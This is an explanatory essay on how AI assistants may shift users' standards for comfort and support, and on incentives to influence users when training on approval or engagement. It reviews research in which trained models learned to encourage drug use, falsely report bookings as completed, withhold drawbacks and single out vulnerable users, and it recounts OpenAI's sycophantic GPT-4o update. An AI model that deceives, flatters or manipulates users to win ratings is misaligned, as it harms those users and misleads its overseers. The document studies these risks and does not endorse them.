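# How AI systems can change the standards by which users judge relief, difficulty and agency

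## Reference points and how they adapt

People judge many experiences by comparison with what they are used to. A person's reference point is the level she treats as normal, and repeated experience can shift it. Psychologists and economists have studied these shifts for most of a century. Their research now also applies to conversational AI systems, which offer comfort, answers and advice within seconds, at any hour, to people who come back daily.

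Take a woman who has used an AI assistant in this way for several months. After a bad day at work she types a few lines and gets a warm reply at once. When she is stuck on an awkward letter she asks for a draft, and the draft appears. Then one evening she rings a friend instead. The friend is kind but tired, takes a while to grasp what happened, and wanders off into a story of her own. The next morning the assistant is down and the woman has to write a letter unaided, and to decide for herself whether to send it. The call comforts her less than such calls used to, the letter seems to need more effort than letters used to need, and the decision feels oddly exposed. Yet the friend may be exactly as kind as she was last year, and the letter no harder than last year's. If so, what has changed is the standard that the woman brings to them. (The case is invented, and it could have gone the other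 way: she might have found the friend a welcome change.)

### From colour vision to happiness

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory between the 1930s and the 1970s. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how a concept that Helson intended for colour vision passed into the psychology of behaviour and then into economics. The article *Psychophysical research and map reading analysis* reduces the theory to two principles, the bipolarity of judgements and the pooling of stimuli. Bipolarity means that people judge along a scale with opposite ends, such as heavy and light, and a neutral point between them. Pooling means that the neutral point reflects many stimuli together. A furniture remover may find a parcel light that a watchmaker finds heavy, because the remover is used to lifting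 heavier things.

The woman's case depends mostly on the assumption of pooling, which implies that warm replies from a machine and telephone calls from a friend shape the same standard. If she kept separate standards for machines and friends, months of chatting with the assistant need not change her view of the friend.

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's idea to happiness and described a "hedonic treadmill". On this account, people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, but they keep pursuing the next success because they wrongly expect the happiness from it to last. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, by Diener, Lucas and Scollon, compares this process to the way people stop noticing a smell. Here, adaptation means that a reference point moves towards what a person repeatedly experiences.

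### A simple rule, worked through

A one-line rule shows how adaptation could produce the woman's evening. Let x(t) be how much comfort an experience offers at time t, on some fixed scale, and r(t) her reference point at that time. What she feels is the difference, x − r. After each experience the reference point moves part of the way towards it:

r(t+1) = r(t) + a[x(t) − r(t)]

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that closes each time. If a = 0, her standard never moves, and if a = 1, her last experience becomes her new standard.

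Suppose the AI gives comfort worth 8, the friend gives comfort worth 5, the woman starts with a reference point of 4, and a = 0.2. The first session with the AI moves her reference point to 4 + 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 4.8. The second moves it to 4.8 + 0.2 × (8 − 4.8) = 5.44, and so on.

| AI sessions so far | Reference point | The AI registers as | The friend would register as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 |
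| 1 | 4.80 | +3.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 5.44 | +2.56 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 6.69 | +1.31 | −1.69 |
| 10 | 7.57 | +0.43 | −2.57 |

After only two sessions, the friend feels worse than neutral, while the AI still feels very good. By the tenth session, the AI feels barely better than normal, even though neither the AI nor the friend has changed.

The AI causes only part of the friend's decline. If the woman had rung the friend ten times and never opened the assistant, her reference point would have risen to about 4.89, and the friend would register as +0.11. Getting used to the friend is therefore enough to remove most of the original +1. The AI accounts for the rest of the fall, from +0.11 to −2.57. The same rule can also lower her reference point. If she now gives up the assistant and rings the friend ten times, it falls to about 5.28 and the friend registers as −0.28, close to neutral again.

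The values 8, 5, 4 and 0.2 are illustrative and do not come from data. The example also assumes that comfort lies on a single scale and that the same share of the gap closes each time, and either assumption may be wrong.

Under the rule, a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 have the same size, but people probably do not weigh them equally. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) builds a theory of consumer choice on the assumption that losses and disadvantages, measured from a reference level, have more impact than gains and advantages. This assumption, called loss aversion, explains how a change of reference point can reverse a preference. Suppose two people with the same tastes can each choose between a quick source of support that knows little about them and a slow one that knows them well. The person used to the slow source would gain speed but lose familiarity by switching,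 and she stays with it because the loss weighs more. The person used to the quick source would gain familiarity but lose speed, so she stays with hers too.

Tversky and Kahneman's theory concerns choices, so applying it to felt comfort is an extension. If losses count double, the assistant's lead over the friend grows from 3 points at the start (+4 against +1) to 5.57 after ten sessions (+0.43 against −5.14). Although the woman now gets far less out of each session with the assistant, she has more reason than before to prefer it to the friend.

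### How complete adaptation is

Under the simple rule, the reference point eventually matches whatever a person keeps experiencing. People's reported happiness does not generally adapt that fully. In the best-known early evidence for the treadmill, Brickman and two co-authors concluded in 1978 that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that people with paraplegia were not much less happy. In 2006 Diener and colleagues calculated from the same figures that the people with spinal cord injuries scored about 0.75 standard deviations below the comparison group, a gap that most psychologists would call large.

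Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative, and they show that adaptation depends on the event. In the German panel data that Diener and colleagues review, marriage briefly raised life satisfaction on average, and people then adapted fairly quickly. Widowed people took about eight years to recover almost fully. Job loss and divorce lowered life satisfaction for a long time. In a separate analysis of two national panels, people with a certified disability of 100% reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level, and the panels showed very little adaptation over an average of seven years. Individuals also differ a good deal. Over 17 years, 24% of the German respondents moved significantly away from their early baseline.

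The evidence on money is similarly mixed. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people whose prizes differed only by chance. An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small effect that showed no sign of fading over the years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because players were surveyed at least five years after the draw, the study cannot show whether winners' everyday feelings rose and then fell back or never rose.

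None of these studies involves AI. They also deal with large single events, whereas a soothing reply is small and arrives every day, so it seems more like the smell that people stop noticing. People could therefore adapt faster and more fully to an assistant than to widowhood, but that is a guess. If adaptation is only partial in the worked example, and the woman's reference point can move only halfway from 4 to 8, it settles at 6 and stands at about 5.79 after ten sessions. The AI still registers as +2.21 and the friend as −0.79, which is below neutral but by much less than with full adaptation.

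Diener and colleagues warn that when people report more happiness than outsiders would expect of them, this may only show that the outsiders forecast poorly. Researchers, including those studying AI use, therefore need to compare people who have had an experience with people who have not, and ideally follow both groups over time.

### When the report changes its meaning

The evidence above consists of self-reports, which can change even when what they describe does not. Education researchers encountered this problem in 1979. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants in a programme to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but told interviewers that the programme had helped them. George Howard and his co-authors proposed that the participants' internal standard of dogmatism had changed, and named this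 effect response shift.

In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz gave "response shift" its standard definition, a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. This change can come about in three ways, and Vanier and colleagues illustrate each with an example of a patient.

- **Recalibration** is a change in the internal standard of measurement. A man rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3, because he has a new idea of what 10 is like. The woman with the assistant might likewise give her friend's support a 5 where she once gave it a 7.
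- **Reprioritisation** is a change in how much the parts of a thing count. After a car crash that leaves lasting motor deficits, relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical functioning does. For the woman, speed may come to count for more in good support, and being known for less.
- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what the thing is. After a depressive disorder a patient may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having once thought of it as physical. "Support" might once have included hearing that one is in the wrong, and later mean only being soothed.

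The comparisons behind such shifts are fairly ordinary. In *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, the evidence of recalibration involved people measuring themselves against their earlier health, others in poorer health, and what they had expected.

Response shift and adaptation are different, although adaptation can cause response shift. If the woman has adapted, the call comforts her less than it used to. If she has only recalibrated, it may comfort her as much as ever, but she rates it lower. A single rating looks the same in both cases, so researchers need special study designs to tell them apart.

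### Preferences that follow the options

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses a related problem in philosophy and economics. In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are too sour to want. A utilitarian who looks only at the satisfaction of wants would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so his indifference does little to justify keeping them from him. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options a person has, so that her satisfaction no longer shows that she is well off.

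For Elster the adjustment happens below awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that his notion covers only this process and involves no objective idea of wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had a different worry. As *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article on young people who turned down higher education, puts the contrast, Sen and Nussbaum were more concerned with self-abnegation, in which people adapt to deprivation by asking little for themselves. All three drew the conclusion that deprived people's own assessments of their wellbeing are likely to be distorted. (When such an adjustment is a harm, and when it is sensible or even admirable, is a moral question that remains in dispute.)

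The woman's rising standard for comfort is not yet an adaptive preference in this sense, because her expectations rose when she gained a richer option. But suppose the friends she now seldom rings stop ringing her, and she then decides she never much liked talking on the telephone. She would be reasoning like the fox, and her contentment with the assistant would no longer be good evidence that she has enough support.

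### What a moved standard is not

Several other changes would produce much the same evening. Months of ready drafts may have made her a worse writer, in which case the letter takes longer or comes out worse, and a stranger could see the difference on the page. If only her standard has moved, the letter is as good as before and just seems harder to write. Or she may have come to expect the friend to be busy or impatient. One good conversation can correct that belief, whereas someone whose standard has moved can know exactly what the friend will offer and still find it inadequate.

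A person can form a habit of using the assistant without her reference point changing. She may open it every evening after dinner without comparing it with anything, and still value a call from her friend as much as she ever did.

Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from a correct discovery. The assistant may give better advice about letters to landlords, and the woman may have found this out. In the worked example, the AI was worth 8 and the friend 5 from the first day, so preferring the AI for comfort was never a mistake on those numbers. Adaptation makes the friend go from pleasant to disappointing even though the friend's worth stays at 5. Timing can help distinguish the two, since a discovery can happen in one session and last through a month without the assistant, while under the update rule a reference point rises with repeated exposure and falls when the exposure stops. Both can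 happen to the same person at once.

### How developers use people's reactions

This is relevant to how companies build AI systems, because they rely partly on people's reactions. In preference-based training, people typically read two or more replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the assistant towards replies that it scores more highly. They can also use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up on a single reply. In engagement optimisation, a company can do without ratings and select outputs for how much they make people use the system, continue a conversation or return the next day.

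The reference point affects these signals to different degrees. When a rater compares two replies side by side, the simple rule gives a felt difference of (x₁ − r) − (x₂ − r), which is x₁ − x₂, so her reference point drops out. Loss aversion would make it matter again, and so would reprioritisation, since a rater who has come to care more about speed or warmth will rank the same two replies differently. A rating of a single reply still depends on r. The same reply, worth 8, registers as +4 to a newcomer and as +0.43 to the woman after ten sessions, when the friend registers as a loss. Her decision to come back tomorrow depends on how both the reply and the alternatives register.

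## Why training on approval or engagement can favour changing the user

A score that depends on a user's reference point can rise because the replies improve or because the user changes. If a developer trains a system on such a score, training can favour replies that change users in ways that raise later scores, whether or not anyone at the company wants users to change. A training objective has an influence incentive if it gives a higher score to a system that changes the user.

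The concern predates chatbots. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces it to a 2020 argument that systems built to predict people's behaviour may end up changing it, and to a 2022 analysis of recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or post. According to that analysis, a recommender can score higher by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account that also covers AI assistants.

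### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Because R stays the same, this model does not account for a user whose judgements change.

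Carroll and colleagues make room for her with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states that the user can reach. Each cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the joint probability of the next world state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the current world state s, the current cognitive state θ and the system's action a. An action can therefore change the reward function by which the user evaluates later actions.

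In this model, the woman's reference point for comfort would be part of θ. Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation or a change of belief should count as a real change in what someone wants. But current methods of learning rewards from people's feedback do not separate these from preferences, so a reward function learned from her ratings would also reflect any shift in her reference point.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function that the user could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it shows them, and returns to his natural state if it does nothing. In each state, Bob judges the two actions as follows.

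| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, and influenced Bob wants it always to. No policy suits both.

### Scoring Bob as he is, and as he was

One objective that seems sensible scores each step by Bob's judgement at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. Leaving Bob alone for H steps scores 10H. Influencing him at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. Recommender systems trained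 on cumulative clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A higher real-time reward does not necessarily mean that Bob is better off, even if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues point out that this conclusion adds up the satisfaction of two different selves as if they used the same scale, which philosophers dispute. They also chose the numbers themselves, as plausible answers that someone might give when asked to rate each action. With a lower reward for influenced Bob, the incentive to influence him would start later or disappear.

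Another option is to learn what Bob wants at the start and use those preferences to score everything that follows. Under this *initial reward*, if Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the best policy is to keep him that way. Even if he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the early preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns after Charlie would have begun to question them.

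A system that maximises initial reward, which scores every outcome by what a person wanted at the start, can also change what that person wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. Because the system scores everything by that ambition, it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it.

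### How far ahead the objective looks

Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the training horizon helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. Influence that takes five steps to carry out cannot arise if training only takes account of the next two. A short horizon may also end before the gains from influence make up for an initial loss of reward, as in Bob's case, where influence yields a net gain only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. Real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough, provided that the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it.

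Training a system to look further ahead can discourage clickbait. A sensational headline earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving such headlines because it doesn't account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, no single horizon length removes every incentive to influence users.

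### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight possible objectives, each with a different answer to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Problem in the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | Favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Favours it even over a single step |
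| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks Bob in; makes the poet miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the user would have had without the system | Still makes the poet miserable |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the system may not alter how the user develops | Usually permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait |
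| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and the system may still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the user could reach; none may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. If the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives the result +100. If the system had left him alone, he would have given it only +10. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles standard preference-based training of language models, in which people judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can score better by flattering or persuading them.

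The paper proposes ParetoUD, which is one of the more cautious options. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and from the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy improves on for everybody. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system influences him instead of leaving him alone, so no policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory can pass. The same test would rule out a good deal of helpful influence.

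Carroll and colleagues expect no formula to settle the matter, and they show why by applying Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat them alike.

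These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but give little evidence of how often it would fail with real users. They also rely on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, which is doubtful when someone has asked an assistant for help. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later theoretical paper, proposes allowing some influence instead of banning it, but limiting its total size and speed by comparing how a user's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. But somebody still has to choose the baseline and the limits.

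### Which way ratings and return visits push

Bob has only two cognitive states, but the woman's reference point can take many values, and training on ratings and training on return visits favour moving it in opposite directions. The derivation below applies Carroll and colleagues' framework to the earlier worked example and is not a published result. In that example, comfort is worth 8 from the assistant and 5 from the friend, and her reference point r starts at 4. The derivation assumes that she judges both against the same reference point, that losses count double, that her rating of a reply equals what she feels, and that she is more likely to return to the assistant the larger its lead over the friend.

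After a reply from the assistant, she feels 8 − r, where r is her reference point, so lowering r by one point raises her rating by one. The benefit lasts because her reference point takes time to climb back. If something lowers it from 4 to 3 before the first of ten sessions, her ratings total about 22.3 instead of 17.9. Replies that dwell on how little support most people get might have this effect.

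Worse replies would also lower her standard, but they would not pay. Under the simple rule, r moves by a(x − r) after each session, so the satisfaction x − r in a session equals that movement divided by a. Over H sessions the total is therefore

[r(H) − r(0)] / a

A user with a lower standard rates the same reply higher. But if the system can vary only the quality of its replies, it earns the highest total rating by giving the best replies every time, and these raise the user's standard the most.

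Whether a user returns to the assistant depends on how it compares with the alternative, here a friend. While r is below 5, the assistant and the friend both count as gains, so r cancels out and the assistant leads by 3. When r is between 5 and 8, the friend counts as a loss. Losses count double, so the assistant's lead becomes (8 − r) + 2(r − 5), or r − 2.

| Reference point | Assistant registers as | Friend registers as | Assistant's lead |
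|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 | 3.00 |
| 5.00 | +3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 6.00 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
| 7.57 | +0.43 | −5.14 | 5.57 |
| 8.00 | 0.00 | −6.00 | 6.00 |

By the tenth session, when r is 7.57, her ratings have fallen almost to zero, while the assistant's lead has nearly doubled. With the same user and the same replies, a company that scored its system on ratings would see a decline, while one that scored it on return visits might see an improvement.

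The result for return visits holds only under certain assumptions. If losses count no more than gains, the assistant's lead is 3 whatever her standard, so raising her standard does not make her return more often. If she would otherwise watch a film, which always feels neutral to her, the assistant's lead shrinks from 4 to 0.43 as her standard rises, and she should come back less often. If she keeps separate standards for machines and friends, both signals can rise together, provided that she expects little of the assistant and a great deal of her friends.

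### Experiments with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues worked out which policies would score best. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary training actually finds such policies, using models that are now old. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and supply the feedback.

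In each round the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers labelled especially good conversations thumbs-up and especially bad ones thumbs-down, trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, and used the updated model in the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individually labelled replies and does not need side-by-side comparisons. They regarded it as a stand-in for stronger future methods.

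They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn approval, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

- In *therapy-talk*, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of encouragement. The model came to encourage them.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool failed, and users could not see this. The model came to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to question whether they should travel at all.
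- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model came to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- In *political-questions*, the model came to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so in therapy-talk the researchers also made most users give sensible feedback. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harm in that 2% and behaved properly with the rest. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. This model scored about the same as before training on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (a model's tendency to affirm or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice). Filtering out harmful conversations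 helped in some settings, but in booking-assistance it replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling.

Harmful behaviour also rose in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to Llama. But the users were simulated, and the experiments did not measure reference points. Each therapy-talk conversation was a single exchange, and the researchers' instructions to the users set how they gave feedback. During training, the models learned to identify users whose approval already did not match their interests, but they did not cause that mismatch.

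Action-advice is closer to Bob's case, because the model's first reply could affect what a user did, and a good experience could then raise the ratings of later replies. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where influencing the user should raise ratings more. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps.

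### Do people reward agreement?

Later research has examined real preference data and the reward models that developers train on them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference-based training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. For light training, the change on a given prompt is approximately

β × Cov(agreement, reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward, and the covariance is taken over the replies that the model would give before this training. In plain terms, agreement increases if the reward model on average scores agreeing replies above correcting ones. If it favours corrections, the same training reduces agreement. Heavy training can behave differently, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores may dominate.

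Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more replies per prompt, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

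In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how strongly replies validated the user in three datasets of human choices. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right, which counts against the idea that people generally reward flattery.

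The datasets differ most when users make an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In these cases, people preferred the more validating reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less validating one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on an open platform, so its stronger preference for validation fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They suggest that training produces more flattery when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is not a proper test of the conjecture.

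Training without human raters can have a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score replies for qualities such as supportiveness. The scoring guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. Across 20 such qualities, a small model trained for the quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when trained for its opposite. The researchers chose these 20 because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. Among 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

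All these studies measure how much replies agree with users. Flattery could change a user's standard for support, or it could please her each time without changing that standard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' ratings to its training. By the company's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

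OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

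OpenAI used users' approval first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the training had worked. Before release, it gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

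OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to dislike, much as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. Influence like that in Bob's example would be harder to catch, because Bob, once influenced, is satisfied in the long term. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

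The episode is good evidence that approval can steer a widely used model towards flattery. It lasted only days, and OpenAI reported no measurement of users' standards before or after it, so it provides no evidence on whether those standards adapted.

Public descriptions of how companies use such signals give more detail about which kinds they use than about how heavily they weight them. *Are you the customer, or the product?*, by the AI safety non-profit LawZero, states that ratings, continued conversations and next-day visits feed into training as substitutes for satisfaction. It compares three replies to someone who wants to quit a job and trade shares after three profitable months. A reply built for engagement asks more questions and offers a daily check-in. One built for approval praises the person's talent. A useful one points out that three months cannot distinguish skill from luck,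 and asks about savings and losses. LawZero does not say which companies train on return visits, and OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update do not give the weight of the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell from them how strong the pressure is in any particular product.

### Influence that nobody aims at

Training can create an incentive to change users even if nobody intends it. No engineer in the GPT-4o episode set out to change what users expect of their friends. At least three different processes can produce such a change, and they call for different evidence.

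**Training can select for influence** when some replies score higher because they change the user. Researchers can test for this, at least in a simulation, by holding the user's standard fixed. If the replies then lose their advantage, they had scored higher because they changed that standard. This can happen without any explicit plan to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

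**Influence can be a side effect.** Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it changes how the user develops, even when that change doesn't improve the score. For example, an objective that rewards only random behaviour takes no account of the user, but the behaviour may still change her. Similarly, when the woman's assistant is trained on ratings, the replies that earn the highest total also raise her standard, even though the higher standard lowers her later ratings. When it is trained on return visits, the higher standard helps the score. Someone who watched only the woman and her assistant could not tell which objective was used, and her friend would seem just as disappointing to her under either.

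Selection also requires that the change in the user affect a later score. If a developer trains on ratings of single replies, a reply's rating doesn't reflect whether it makes a friend seem disappointing three weeks later. This is a good reason to doubt that current training selects strongly for slow changes in people's standards. Such changes may instead affect which version of a model the company chooses. OpenAI says that it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests. If a test lasted long enough for users' standards to shift, a version that raised them could be chosen for its higher usage, even though no single reply had been rewarded for the change. This is an inference from how the tests work, and OpenAI does not report that it has happened.

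*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' own comments, reports that some people who notice flattery stop talking to the assistant and use it only for practical tasks. When such users leave, the average rating can rise, which can look as if the remaining users have changed. Suppose 60 of 100 users rate a flattering assistant at +4 and the other 40 rate it at −1, giving an average of 2. If 30 of the 40 leave, the average rises to about 3.3, although no one's standard has changed. A company that trains on the remaining users' ratings will then move further towards flattery, and more of the dissatisfied users may leave. A study that follows users over time must keep track of those who quit to distinguish this effect from adaptation.

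## What personalisation and persuasion add

The worked example has so far given the assistant's replies a fixed worth, but many assistants now tailor their replies to the user. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, note that ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and adapt later replies to it. If the woman's assistant remembers her landlord and last week's quarrel, its comfort may suit her better. If that raised the worth of its replies from 8 to 9, the simple rule would put her reference point after ten sessions at 8.46 instead of 7.57, and the friend would register as −3.46 instead of −2.57.

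It is hard to say whether tailoring does this to real people, because most experiments on tailoring study persuasion. An assistant can change what the woman believes (her landlord is breaking the law), what she chooses (she sends the letter), or the standard by which she judges (a letter that would have satisfied her last year now seems clumsy). Any of these can change without the others, so she might send the letter while still doubting its legal argument. A single rating may not show which of them changed. She may rate a new tax more highly because she has learned a fact about it or because she has come to care more about fairness than about cost, and only the second is a change of standard.

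### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The model had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

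The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They added each participant's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's instructions. They trained models on this information together with nine demographic and political details. They also gave all of it to a reward model that chose among candidate replies. Separately, they estimated the effect of other changes to the models.

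| Change to the model | Added effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods pooled | 0.43 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
| The same, models already trained by their developers | 0.63 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o compared with an older one | 3.50 |

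No single method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By contrast, the best prompt made models up to 27% more persuasive, and extra training for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. The researchers deliberately built an incentive to influence people. They trained the persuasion reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, and the system then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is more surprising. It was about eight times the effect of personalisation, although the versions differed only in the training that OpenAI had added after the initial stage.

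Factual claims probably accounted for most of the persuasion. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions, and a model can make such claims with little information about the user. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

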